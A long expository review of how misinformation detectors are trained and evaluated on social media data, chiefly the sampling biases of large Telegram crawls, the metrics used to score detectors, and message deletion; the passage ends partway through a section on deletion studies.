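# Misinformation detection models trained on social media data: what the available datasets can and cannot support

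## What a misinformation detector learns from

A misinformation detector is a computer model that takes in a message, a claim or the name of a source and assigns it to a class such as "misinformation" or "factual". A training program derives the detector's rules from examples, which for social media are posts that researchers have gathered from Twitter (now X), Telegram, WhatsApp, Reddit and similar services. Some of these collections hold more than a hundred million messages, but people have read and labelled only a tiny share, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Most of the conclusions anyone can draw about a detector depend on how those few messages were labelled and which messages were used to test it.

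### What counts as misinformation

Researchers define misinformation differently. Of the 150 academics who took part in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* in the winter of 2022–23, 43% defined it as false and misleading information, and another 30% defined it as such information spread unintentionally. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of regulation, uses the narrower definition and reserves "disinformation" for deliberate deceit. From here on, misinformation means false or misleading content, regardless of whether the sender means to deceive. This is the practical definition for work on detectors, because a rumour has the same text whether or not the person forwarding it believes it.

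Including "misleading" content considerably broadens what a detector has to find. *RCMN* (2026) classifies as misleading both authentic content placed in the wrong time or place, such as a photograph of a flood posted with the wrong year, and posts that omit relevant facts. A misleading post may therefore contain only true sentences. Of the surveyed experts, 77% said satire does not qualify as misleading.

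### Four predictions under one name

Suppose that a Telegram channel called Northside Alert posts the following (channel and message are both invented): "The water board has known since Monday that our tap water is contaminated. The papers are silent. Forward this." A "misinformation detector" might predict any of four things about it:

- whether the claim is false, which depends on the state of the water;
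- whether the source is unreliable, which depends on the record of Northside Alert or of a website it links to;
- whether the message resembles known misinformation, such as a water scare that fact-checkers have already debunked;
- whether somebody should check it, which depends on its making a factual statement of some consequence, true or not.

Three of these are stages of automated fact-checking as *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The system picks out a claim, compares it with claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with, retrieves evidence, and then gives a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a series of fact-checking competitions, deals with a further step, writing the full article. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) points out that retrieval and verification cost too much to run on every statement, so a cheaper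 model first filters for statements that evidence could settle. A high score on that filtering step is not evidence that a model can tell true claims from false ones.

Some claims are unusable at every later stage because their text leaves out too much. A claim is answerable if its text gives enough context for someone to check whether it is true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) gives an unanswerable example, a claim that "the senator" called the earth flat, without saying which senator. The Northside Alert post is also unanswerable on its own, because "our tap water" could be anywhere, but it becomes answerable once the channel's description, which names the town, is added.

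A source-level label is a rating of a website or channel that researchers apply to everything it publishes. These labels take little work to apply and don't depend on fact-checks of individual claims, so they are available as soon as a post appears. However, they cover few posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) matched the links in posts on X against lists of low- and high-credibility sites and obtained labels for about 2.2% of its records.

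*False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of labelling any post that links to an unreliable site as misinformation. It argues that this practice misses anything shared without a link and assumes that unreliable sources publish only falsehoods, when skilled propagandists avoid lies that readers could catch. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) suggests that labelling by source may also fail for reliable sources. The dataset pairs medical articles with fact-checked claims and uses models to predict whether each article supports the claim. Among pairs from reliable sources, 17% were labelled false and 20% true, with the rest unknown. These labels are predictions and contain errors, but in the dataset's own evaluation they were more accurate than labels based on the source's reputation alone.

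### Channels, groups and forwards

Telegram's large chats are either channels, where only administrators post, or groups, where members can post too. A channel's posts appear under its name, and new subscribers can read its entire history, according to Telegram's *Channels FAQ*. A researcher who discovers the channel Northside Alert today can therefore download its posts from years ago, except any the administrators have deleted. Telegram caps groups at 200,000 members but does not limit a channel's subscribers. A channel can also be linked to a group. *The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes channels with an attached chat where subscribers talk among themselves.

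A forward is a message passed on from one chat to another, and on Telegram it usually names the channel it came from. Baumgartner's team counted 8.1% of the messages in their collection as forwards and noted that Telegram did not limit how often users could forward a message. Researchers also use forwards to find channels, because Telegram publishes no central directory of them. They start from a set of chosen channels, called seeds, and add every new channel that a forward points to. This method, called a snowball crawl, tends to over-represent widely forwarded channels (popularity bias), and it cannot find a channel that nobody in the crawl forwards. Gangopadhyay, Dessí and colleagues (2025) explain in *TeleScope* that Telegram shows how often users forwarded a post but not where the copies went, so a researcher has to reconstruct the post's path from the chats that received it.

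WhatsApp is harder to observe because it encrypts messages end to end by default. Researchers can study only the groups they can join and the chats that members share with them. WhatsApp also lets users forward a message to at most five chats at once, as described in its *more changes to forwarding*, and it later cut this to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp marks these messages, but *Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that much duplicated content lacked the mark and that users could easily get around the limits.

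Telegram appeals to researchers partly because Twitter, now X, became harder to use. For years Twitter was the default source of social media data because outsiders could request posts in bulk through its API, the interface that lets other programs retrieve data. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite X's recent restrictions on the API as a reason to look elsewhere. The restrictions also affect older datasets, because some contain only tweet IDs, which are useless to anyone who cannot fetch the text. Thibault and colleagues had to leave seven tweet datasets out of one experiment because of X's limits. Telegram also moderates little, so there is more misinformation to find.

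### From one message to a tested detector

Building a detector takes four steps, and the Northside Alert post can go through all of them.

First, a crawler requests a channel's history from Telegram and stores the text of each post with its date, view count and the channel's identity. If the post is a forward, the record includes where it came from.

Each post then needs a label. A person could call the water board, read the laboratory results and mark the post "misinformation" or "factual", but that might take an hour per post. A quicker alternative is a weak label, which an automatic rule assigns without anyone checking the post. One example is a source-level label applied automatically to every post from that source.

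During training, a language model first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A further layer converts the embedding into a probability that the text is misinformation. The training program compares that probability with the text's label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the difference, repeating this many times across all the labelled messages. No step checks whether any water is actually contaminated, so if most training posts containing the word "contaminated" happen to be false, the word alone will raise the probability. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

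The last step is a test on labelled messages that the program did not use in training. Here is an invented result for 1,000 of them:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are misinformation, 80 out of 125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of misinformation that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

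$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. When there are several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, called the macro F1. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is 93.5% here, but a program that never flags anything would reach 90%.

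F1 leaves out the 855 harmless messages that the detector rightly passed. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts. With TP for the 80 true positives, FN for the 20 false negatives, FP for the 45 false positives and TN for the 855 true negatives:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} \approx 0.68$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0 however unequal the classes are.

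### Why precision depends on the stream

All of these scores describe a test set in which one message in ten is misinformation. The base rate, the share of all messages in a stream that are misinformation, may be very different where someone wants to use the detector. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Out of *N* messages, *bN* are misinformation and the detector catches *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the first catch divided by everything flagged, and *N* cancels:

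$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When *b* is 10%, the formula gives the precision of 0.64 shown in the table. If the same detector runs on a stream where 1% of messages are misinformation, precision drops to about 0.14, so six of every seven flags are false alarms. F1 falls to 0.24 and MCC to 0.32. On a test set that is half misinformation, precision would be 0.94. Since precision varies this much for the same detector, it is hard to interpret without the base rate.

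### Random splits, later posts and transfer

The choice of test messages matters just as much. In a random split, researchers shuffle all the labelled messages and set some aside for the test. Copies of the Northside Alert post, or other posts about the same scare, can then appear in both the training and test data, so the detector scores well by recognising an event it was trained on. A chronological split avoids this by making all training data older than all test data.

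Bazdyrev (2025), in *Russo-Ukrainian war disinformation detection in suspicious Telegram channels*, used about 1,500 posts from 56 channels, which annotators had sorted into three levels of suspicion. A multilingual language model with a newly trained final layer reached a macro F1 of 0.55 on shuffled posts from July 2023, but 0.44 and 0.42 on two sets of posts from September. Bazdyrev attributes the gap to changes in topic and vocabulary. That is plausible, but the mix of classes also changed, which may explain some of the drop. Always guessing the most common class scored 0.26 in July and 0.29 in September, which implies that suspicious posts had become rarer.

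Researchers can also test a detector on another language or platform. Transfer means using a detector on a different kind of material from its training data, and zero-shot transfer means the detector had no labelled examples of the new kind. Applying a detector trained on German Telegram posts to Portuguese WhatsApp messages would be a hard case of zero-shot transfer, because the language, topics and writing habits all change together.

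### How unlabelled messages get used

Because labels are so scarce, researchers have found several uses for the millions of unlabeled messages. The simplest is to select from them the messages that people should label. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, had 134,213 Reddit posts about cancer and could get expert labels for only 400. A random sample would have contained very little misinformation, so they ran several language models on the posts and, from those the models agreed about, sampled 200 likely positives and 200 likely negatives. The experts judged 40% of the 400 to be misinformation. Two models later run on the remaining posts both flagged only 1.29%.

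Pessianzadeh and colleagues rightly warn against reading either figure as the true prevalence, because the sampling fixed the first and the second counts only posts on which two imperfect models agreed. Their method also tends to miss borderline posts. Active learning, as in *Lifelong Evolution* (2025), instead picks items that differ from one another and then items about which the model is uncertain. Both methods make better use of experts' time, but experts still have to judge the posts, and the base rate has to come from a separate random sample.

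Unlabelled text can also be used to train the language model itself further, by hiding words in the posts and adjusting the model to guess them. Bazdyrev did this with 250,000 posts from the same channels, and macro F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.62 on the shuffled July posts and from 0.42–0.44 to 0.47–0.50 on the September ones. However, the extra posts ran from July to October 2023 and so covered the test period, whereas a detector in actual use could not be trained on future posts.

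The model learns vocabulary and context in this way, but gets no information about which posts are true. Even the labels in Bazdyrev's data did not directly indicate whether a post was true. Annotators received tips to rate reports of a new US aid package as unsuspicious and videos of mobilisation in Ukraine as surely suspicious, so a better score partly means closer agreement with a list of topics.

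Forwards supply a different kind of information. In *MisinfoTeleGraph*, Kalkbrenner, Solopova and colleagues (2025) built a network in which channels and messages are points and each posting or forward is a line between them. A graph neural network then blends the numbers that describe each point with those of its neighbours. After four rounds, the description of a message reflects the other posts in its channel and the channels that forwarded it. If the channels that forward the Northside Alert post also forward a lot of known misinformation, its score goes up. This can help a great deal when a post is only three sentences long. But the evidence is about the channels that spread a message, so an accurate warning about the water would get much the same score if the same channels spread it.

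The network of forwards is also incomplete, because many channels copy and paste posts instead of forwarding them. In *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started with 70,595 messages linked by forwards and found another 10,774 by searching for posts with nearly the same meaning.

Finally, weak labels can turn unlabelled messages into training examples. Kalkbrenner and colleagues compared Telegram messages with a store of fact-checks and news articles, and when the similarity passed a threshold, they gave the message the label of the matching text. This can multiply the number of labelled examples with almost no extra work. But Kekatos and colleagues observe that the field has no stated criterion for when two claims count as the same, and the Northside Alert post shows why one is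 needed. A fact-check of a false water scare from five years ago would match it closely, even if the water really is contaminated this year. The water board's denial would also match, since it uses the same words. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* handles denials by recording whether each article agrees with the claim or contradicts it, and reversing the label for articles that contradict it.

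New stories are harder to label, because a rule that matches messages to known falsehoods will miss them. Vistak and colleagues took a list of pro-Russian narratives that fact-checkers had compiled in 2022 and 2023 and applied it to messages from December 2024 to February 2026. Annotators who read 412 of those messages by hand found gaps in the list and had to add 20 narrower storylines in six new categories. Random mistakes in weak labels partly cancel out over a large training set, but collecting more messages does not fix a gap like this, because the same error recurs with every message on the missing subject.

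## Three large Telegram crawls and the channels they reach

Researchers get many of their unlabelled Telegram messages from large snowball crawls. Three of these, TGDataset, TeleScope and TeraGram, aim to cover Telegram as a whole rather than one subject or country. The largest holds about fifty times as many messages as the smallest, but size is a poor guide to which channels a dataset contains.

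### What each dataset contains

The Pushshift dataset of 2020 was the forerunner of all three crawls. Baumgartner and colleagues started from 124 channels about right-wing extremist politics and 137 about cryptocurrency, mostly in English, and followed forwarded messages to other channels until they had 27,801. They published 317 million messages, including the text. *Junk News Distribution on Telegram* (2020) used the dataset to study which English-language news sources were most visible on Telegram. Such results partly reflect the starting channels, since extremist and cryptocurrency channels probably share different news sites from channels about football or cooking.

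In *TGDataset*, La Morgia, Mei and Mongardini (2025) tried to avoid this problem by choosing seeds from many subjects. They took the 100 channels with the most subscribers on TGStat, a commercial registry of Telegram channels, and found that these belonged to 18 categories, such as sport, religion and medicine. They then used the ten most popular channels in each category as seeds, 180 in all, and reached 120,979 channels from them. At the end they returned to every channel and downloaded its posts up to 31 July 2022, so all the histories stop on the same day. The release has 498 million messages and again includes their text.

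For TeleScope, Gangopadhyay and colleagues also chose their seed channels from TGStat. They took the top 100 by subscribers, by citations (how often other channels or users refer to a channel) and by reach (how many people view its posts), which gave 251 different seeds. Between February and October 2024 their crawler discovered 1.21 million channels, collected descriptive data on 534,137 and downloaded the full history of 71,048. The public release omits message text for privacy reasons. GESIS, the German social science institute that hosts the data, keeps the text in a secure data centre and accepts requests for access. Anyone can download the dates, view counts, hashtags, links and a map of which channels forward which. These public data are enough to study how posts spread but not to train a text-based detector.

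*TeraGram* (Golovin, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) is much bigger, with 5.95 billion messages collected between May and November 2025. Its crawl started from the 100 largest channels in the politics category of another registry. The metadata is available to everyone, and the text to qualified researchers on request.

| Dataset | Seeds | Downloaded in full | Messages | Text in the public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
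| Pushshift | about 250, on extremism and cryptocurrency | 27,801 channels | 317 million | yes |
| TGDataset | 180, ten from each of 18 categories | 120,979 channels | 498 million | yes |
| TeleScope | 251, from three popularity rankings | 71,048 channels | 120 million | no, on request |
| TeraGram | 100, all political | 711,782 channels and 10,060 groups | 5.95 billion | no, on request |

None of the four labels individual messages as true or false, and none includes images or video.

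### How a snowball crawl finds a channel

The procedure is a loop. In La Morgia's version it goes as follows:

1. Take a channel from the list and download its messages.
2. Pick out the forwards and read off where each one came from.
3. If the source is a channel that is not yet on the list, add it. If it is a user or a group, ignore it.
4. Go back to step 1, and carry on until the list is empty or time runs out.

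The crawler can only go from a forward back to its source, never from a post to the channels that copied it. Here are six invented channels and the posts they forward:

| Channel | Forwards |
|---|---|
| A | 40 posts from B, 2 from C |
| B | 30 posts from D, 5 from A |
| C | 6 posts from E |
| D | 10 posts from B, 1 from C |
| E | nothing |
| F | 50 posts from A |

A crawl that starts from A finds B and C in A's history. B then leads to D, and C leads to E. D's forwards all come from channels already on the list, so the crawl ends with five channels. It misses F, even though F has forwarded 50 posts from A. Those forwards appear in F's own history, which the crawler would read only after finding F, so running the crawl longer would not find it. F could be a small local channel, like Northside Alert before anyone else forwarded its posts.

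The choice of seed can change which channels a crawl reaches. Crawls from A, B and D all lead to the same five channels, but a crawl from C leads only to E, and a crawl from E stops immediately because E forwards nothing.

Once the crawler has read part of Telegram, a channel's chance of discovery depends on how often others forward it. If the crawler has read a share *p* of all forwards, chosen at random, and other channels have forwarded a channel's posts *k* times, then

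$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 10%, a channel with one forward has a 10% chance of being discovered. With ten forwards the chance is 65%, and with fifty it is above 99%. This difference is the basic source of popularity bias, which arises even when nobody decides to favour popular channels.

Channels mostly forward messages from similar channels, so real forwards are far from random. La Morgia's team found 236 channels that promote a conspiracy theory called Sabmyk and mainly repost one another's messages. A crawler that finds one of them will soon find the others. To find 236 unconnected local news channels, it would need a separate forward from somewhere in the crawl for each one. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026), a study of Telegram chats during student protests in Italy, likewise lists bias toward connected chats as one limitation of its snowball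 sample.

The same tendency can pull a crawl away from the subjects it started with. Marketing was one of TGDataset's 18 seed categories, but it is not among the main topics that La Morgia's team later identified in the English-language channels. Carding, the trade in stolen credit card details and goods bought with them, was not a seed category but accounts for 7.5% of those channels. La Morgia and colleagues attribute the shift to their crawling method, which is more likely to bring in channels from large networks that forward a lot. They also argue that their varied seeds should make TGDataset more representative than Pushshift. That may be true, but a crawl that drifts this far can still produce an unbalanced dataset.

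### TeraGram's download queue

Telegram limits how quickly an account can request data, so even with 200 accounts, Golovin's team could download only 711,782 (16%) of the 4,382,659 channels their crawler discovered.

The team ranked every waiting channel by the number of forwards from it in the chats they had already downloaded, and the crawler always downloaded the top channel next. In the toy network, suppose there is time for only three downloads, starting from A. A's history contains 40 forwards from B and 2 from C, so the crawler downloads B. B's history contains 30 forwards from D, which puts D ahead of C, so the crawler downloads D. D's history contains one more forward from C, but there is no time for a fourth download, so the dataset consists of A, B and D.

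C is on the list of discovered channels, but its messages are missing. E is missing entirely because only C would have led to it. The queue therefore adds to popularity bias by leaving out the messages of less-forwarded channels and any channels that can be reached only through them. In TeraGram, about 3.67 million channels were discovered but not collected, like C, and the channels that were never discovered, like E, cannot be counted.

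Golovin and colleagues give two reasons for this design. It captures the hubs of the network first, so the most influential channels are in the data no matter when the crawl stops. It also protects privacy, since people who write in a small public chat may not expect a large audience to see their messages. The privacy argument is stronger for groups, where ordinary members post, than for channels, which make up nearly all of the chats in TeraGram.

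Golovin's team report that their data favour popular chats and leave out private ones. The crawler also could not reach any chat outside the connected part of the network that contained the seeds. The team advise caution about extending the findings to settings where private or little-seen conversations matter.

The queue also affects tests on later posts, because the crawler downloaded each chat only once. The histories of the most-forwarded channels therefore tend to end early in the collection period, while the posts from autumn 2025 come from channels that waited longer in the queue. Training a detector on TeraGram messages from 2024 and testing it on messages from October 2025 would change the kind of channel as well as the date. TGDataset avoids this problem because all its histories end at the same time.

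The crawls also contain many small channels. Of the 120,142 TGDataset channels that Telegram has neither verified nor marked as scams, 62% (some 74,000) have 1,000 or fewer subscribers. Half of the channels in Pushshift had at most 864 users. The procedure La Morgia's team describe does not rank channels by forwards, so a single forward could be enough to include a tiny channel.

However, popularity bias depends on proportions, and nobody knows what proportion of Telegram's public channels are small. If 95% of them have 1,000 subscribers or fewer, a dataset in which only 62% do under-represents them badly. Subscribers and forwards also measure different kinds of popularity. TeraGram's queue would place a channel with 500 subscribers whose posts are widely forwarded ahead of one with 50,000 subscribers whose posts nobody forwards.

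How much the bias matters depends on what a detector is for. A collection of widely forwarded channels is close to what a fact-checking organisation needs to catch posts that are already spreading between channels. The same collection is a poor basis for estimating how common misinformation is across Telegram, or for predicting how many false alarms the detector would raise in small local channels.

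### Whether different seeds lead to the same channels

One defence of snowball crawls is that the choice of seeds hardly affects which channels they reach. Gangopadhyay and colleagues checked this by tracing which of TeleScope's downloaded channels each of their three seed lists led to. The list based on subscribers led to 64,889 channels, the one based on reach to 64,817 and the one based on citations to 64,803, with 64,791 channels common to all three. The team suggests that certain channels act as hubs, so crawls starting from different seeds converge on the same channels.

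Alvisi, Tardelli and Tesconi (2024), in *Unraveling the Italian and English Telegram Conspiracy Spheres through Message Forwarding*, ran a more demanding test of how much a crawl's results depend on its seeds. Their first crawl started from 43 Italian chats found by searching TGStat for pandemic conspiracy theories, and collected 1,346 chats. The second started from 28 new seeds, taken from a published blacklist of Italian disinformation channels, and collected 1,591 chats, 80% of which were also in the first crawl. They conclude that their picture of the Italian conspiracy scene does not depend much on the seeds.

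TeraGram offers some unplanned support for the same view, because the language of its seeds did not determine the language of the chats it reached. Of its 100 seeds, 82 are in English, 9 in Russian and none in Farsi, and many of the English ones are pro-Trump or QAnon channels. But 56% of the chats it collected are Russian, 15% are Farsi and only 6% are English.

These results are good evidence that crawls from different popular channels reach the same part of Telegram, but much weaker evidence that this part is typical of the whole. In the toy network, crawls from A, B and D all find the same five channels and miss F. With TeraGram's queue and only three downloads, each crawl collects the same three channels, A, B and D, which are half the network.

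The seed sets within each test were also similar. TeleScope's three lists came from one registry and contained only channels at the top of its rankings. Both of Alvisi's sets consisted of conspiracy or disinformation channels. Neither test started a crawl from little-known channels, or from Italian channels about football or local news.

A calculation that ecologists use to count animals shows how a high overlap can mislead. If two independent catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ animals, and *m* animals appear in both, the size of the whole population is roughly

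$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The formula gives a total of about 1,680 chats for the two Italian crawls, which would mean that the first crawl found 80% of them. This estimate can be far too low if some chats are easier to find than others, because the formula assumes that all are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant chats, of which 1,600 are well connected, and each crawl has a 90% chance of finding a well-connected chat and a 1% chance of finding any other. Each crawl would then collect about 1,524 chats, and about 1,297 of these would appear in both. The overlap would be 85% and the formula would estimate a total of about 1,800 chats, even though each crawl had missed 85% of the 10,000.

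The numbers in this example are invented, but Alvisi's results show a similar pattern. The chats that only the second crawl found were smaller on average, and forwards connected them to fewer other chats. Alvisi and colleagues take this as evidence that the missing chats had little influence, which is fair for a study of influence. They acknowledge that their method could miss smaller chats.

Seed channels may also still influence one part of a dataset when the dataset as a whole no longer resembles them. TeraGram's English-language messages include topics such as election fraud, antisemitic narratives and claims that climate change is a hoax, while its Russian ones are more often about everyday interests such as books and music. Golovin's team link the difference to how people use Telegram in different countries, but some of it could come from starting the English part of the crawl among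 pro-Trump and QAnon channels.

TGDataset started from broader seeds, so it allows a rough check on how much TeraGram's seeds shaped its topics. About 22% of TGDataset's English channels deal with video-game modding, carding or Indian education, and none of TeraGram's 40 largest English topics matches these. The comparison is inconclusive because the two teams used different methods to find topics, one counted channels while the other counted messages, and their data end three years apart. TGDataset also has many English channels about US politics, COVID-19 and extremism, which suggests that TeraGram's seeds do not fully explain its mix of topics.

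### A crawl that favoured one political side

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, found a clear case of this bias in their own data. They collected channels about the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts to build a simulated Telegram, which they used to test detectors of coordinated campaigns. They chose six seed channels with a range of political outlooks, including Middle East Eye, the Kyiv Independent and pro-Russian channels.

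Only three of the six seed channels forward posts from other channels, and all three belong to what the study calls the pro-Russian or alternative-geopolitics sphere. The mainstream outlets forward nothing, so, as with channel E, the crawl could not find new channels through them. The crawl therefore grew almost entirely from the three channels that forward posts, even though the list of seeds was balanced.

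To correct this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis searched for channels using Telegram's own search, with five terms for each of five perspectives: neutral, Israeli, Palestinian or Arab, Western media, and Iranian. They left out pro-Russian terms because the crawl had already brought in too many pro-Russian channels. The search returned 164 channels. To qualify, a channel needed at least 5,000 subscribers and at least 30 messages in the six months of the study, with at least a tenth of those messages about the conflict, and no scam or fake warning from Telegram. Thirty channels qualified, two of which appeared to be copies of news outlets.

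The remaining 28 channels are a seventh of the 195 in the final dataset but posted half of its messages about the conflict. They include well-known channels such as Al Jazeera English, *The Times of Israel* and the Israeli military's official channel. Only 2.7% of their messages are forwards, compared with about 12% for the other channels. A much larger crawl would probably have found Al Jazeera English, but a snowball crawl can miss prominent sources if they are outside the groups of channels that forward one another's posts.

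A detector trained on the uncorrected data would have had few examples of ordinary war reporting from major news outlets. If most of its "factual" examples had also come from one political sphere, it might have learned to associate the other side's vocabulary with misinformation.

The correction was only partial. After the search, Israeli channels still accounted for just 5% of the messages about the conflict. A further search for Israeli news outlets found none that qualified, because the large ones publish in Hebrew and the dataset covers only English and Russian text. The requirement of 5,000 subscribers also introduces a popularity bias. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore do not claim that the sample is representative, and they report their detectors' errors separately for each political perspective. Other researchers could easily do the same if someone has labelled the channels.

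### Russian, English and the idea of a global sample

La Morgia's team wanted TGDataset to be a global snapshot of Telegram. The mix of languages in the three large crawls suggests how difficult that is:

| Dataset | Data up to | Russian | English | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDataset | July 2022 | 35.5% | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| TeleScope | October 2024 | 82.3% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| TeraGram | November 2025 | 56% | 6% | 15% |

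The Russian share rose from 36% in TGDataset to 56% in TeraGram, and the English share fell from 16% to 6%. Telegram's users may have changed in the three years between them, but differences between the crawls are a more likely explanation for much of the variation. If real change explained all the figures, the Russian share would have more than doubled by 2024 and then dropped by a third within about a year.

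Differences in how each team measured language explain only a small part of the gap between 36% and 82%. La Morgia's team assigned a language to a channel if more than half of its messages were in that language, and calculated shares of all channels. Golovin's team looked at the first 100 messages of each chat and dropped the unclear cases. Their 33,829 English chats would be just under 5% of everything they downloaded, so the 6% seems to be a share of the chats with a clear language.

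The structure of the network probably matters more. Golovin's team found that in 83% of forwards, the source and the receiving chat use the same language. Telegram is therefore a set of language communities with comparatively few links between them. A crawler occasionally crosses from one community to another and explores each at a different pace, so the final mix of languages depends on which links it happened to find and when the team stopped. In almost half of the forwards between languages, either the source or the receiving chat was in English.

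A stricter version of this problem arises in surveys in which participants recruit one another. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026) observes that if a population consists of several separate networks, researchers need seeds in each one. Even then, there is no principled way to weight the results into a single estimate. Telegram's language communities are not completely separate, but the difficulty is similar. Nobody can adjust TeleScope's 82% to the true Russian share without knowing what fraction of each community the crawler had covered.

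A misinformation detector's average score on any of these datasets mostly reflects its performance in Russian. The ratio of Russian to English chats is about nine to one in TeraGram, two to one in TGDataset and twenty to one in TeleScope. A detector that works well in Russian and badly in English would score well overall on all three, and best on TeleScope. It is safer to report results for each language separately.

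A bigger dataset may also add little in the language a researcher needs. TeraGram has six times as many chats as TGDataset but only 1.7 times as many English ones, and its text is harder to obtain. TGDataset may therefore be more practical for a quick study of English channels, as long as posts from before August 2022 are recent enough.

### The missing random sample

Comparing a crawl with a random sample of channels would measure its bias directly, but no published study appears to have done this for Telegram. Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026) note in *TeleHunt*, a study of cybercrime on Telegram, that no earlier work had systematically tested how the choice of seeds and the kind of reference a crawler follows affect its coverage. In their experiments, changing the kind of reference while keeping the same seeds changed the number of communities found more than tenfold. Chats also refer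 to each other in ways other than forwards, so a crawl that follows only forwards may miss much of what other routes would reach.

Telegram has no central directory to sample from, and the closest substitute is a registry such as TGStat. In *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse*, Perlo, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) used TGStat to choose groups without a snowball crawl. Russian was the main language in 38% of the 669 groups they analysed and English in 34%, a far more even mix than in TeleScope or TeraGram.

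Their figures cannot serve as a benchmark, however. Perlo and colleagues studied groups rather than channels, took them from TGStat's top-100 lists, and kept only subjects in which they could join at least ten English-language groups, which raises the English share. TGStat is also incomplete. It listed almost 1.9 million channels and groups, while TeraGram's crawler found more than 4.5 million.

Without a random sample, a snowball crawl is what survey researchers call a convenience sample, made up of whatever was easiest to reach. According to *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* (2020), early proponents of snowball sampling believed it could support statistical inference, but later work identified several sources of bias. One is that the starting sample is unlikely to be representative. Telegram researchers do not aim for a representative starting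 sample, since they deliberately choose the most popular channels.

Some teams combine several ways of finding channels. *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (2026) used a snowball crawl, keyword searches and the channels that Telegram recommends as "similar". A keyword search can find a channel that nobody forwards. Recommendations help less, since the recommended channels often share an audience with the seed channel, and Telegram has not published how it selects them. Neither method gives each channel a known chance of selection, which an estimate for the whole platform would require.

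TeraGram does allow a partial test. Golovin's team have a list of about 3.67 million channels that their crawler discovered but did not download. They could download a random sample of a few thousand and compare the sample's languages, subjects and linked websites with those of the channels already in the dataset. This would measure how much the download queue biases the dataset, but it would still leave out every channel in F's position.

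## Deleted messages and missing images in Telegram data

A crawler can download only the messages that are still in a Telegram channel when it runs. Administrators, moderators and ordinary members often delete messages, so the downloaded histories used to train detectors are incomplete. Most large datasets also leave out images and video, and many contain the same text several times.

### Comparing live messages with a later download

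Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025), in *A Telegram Dataset of Propaganda and its Moderation*, identified missing messages by collecting data in two ways. Their dataset has 17.3 million messages from 13 channels, almost all in Russian and most of them readers' comments on the channels' posts. From 16 August to 16 October 2023, a program saved every new message in 11 of the channels as it arrived. The team also used Telegram's export function to retrieve stored chat histories, in some cases covering the previous 36 months. If a message was in the live collection but not in the export, someone had deleted it.

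This comparison works for only ten of the channels. The team found two others too late to record them live, and a third, Donrf, deletes its history every day. The live collection has 90,600 messages from Donrf, but a researcher relying on the export would have found almost none of them.

Between 10% and 50% of messages disappeared, depending on the channel. The team's earlier paper on the same data, *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2024), gives a slightly lower minimum of 7.9%, for a left-wing channel called Rudoi. Annotators labelled Rudoi first because so much of its history was intact.

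The data do not show who deleted each message. Kireev's team believe the channels' moderators deleted most of them, since the team have no evidence that users often delete their own comments in public chats.

The team also labelled messages from two networks of propaganda accounts, a large pro-Russian one and a smaller pro-Ukrainian one. These accounts reply to other people's comments with prewritten political texts. Annotators recognised them by their usernames, which were either random strings or Western names, and by replies that ignored the comment they answered. Moderators of the entertainment channel Topor deleted propaganda about as often as other messages. Moderators of the Belarusian news channel Nexta and the Russian state broadcaster RT deleted propaganda more often than other messages, although Kireev and colleagues cannot explain why RT did so. An export could therefore show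 very different amounts of propaganda for two channels that received the same amount.

Deletion is not a reliable label for propaganda, because moderators also remove spam and insults, and they miss some propaganda. The propaganda labels record whether an account belongs to one of the two networks, not whether its messages are true.

Live collection is also hard to scale up. The researcher has to choose the channels in advance and cannot recover messages that disappeared before the program started. This is why the dataset covers 13 channels, while TeraGram covers more than 700,000.

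### How quickly messages disappear

Buehling (2023), in *Message Deletion on Telegram*, measured deletion by downloading the same chats repeatedly. He chose the 25 largest groups and 25 largest channels he could find from Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. In January and February 2022, he downloaded each chat about every 25 minutes and tracked each message for five days. He checked once more in September, seven months after the messages were posted. The final dataset contains 29,963 messages from 22 channels and 24 groups.

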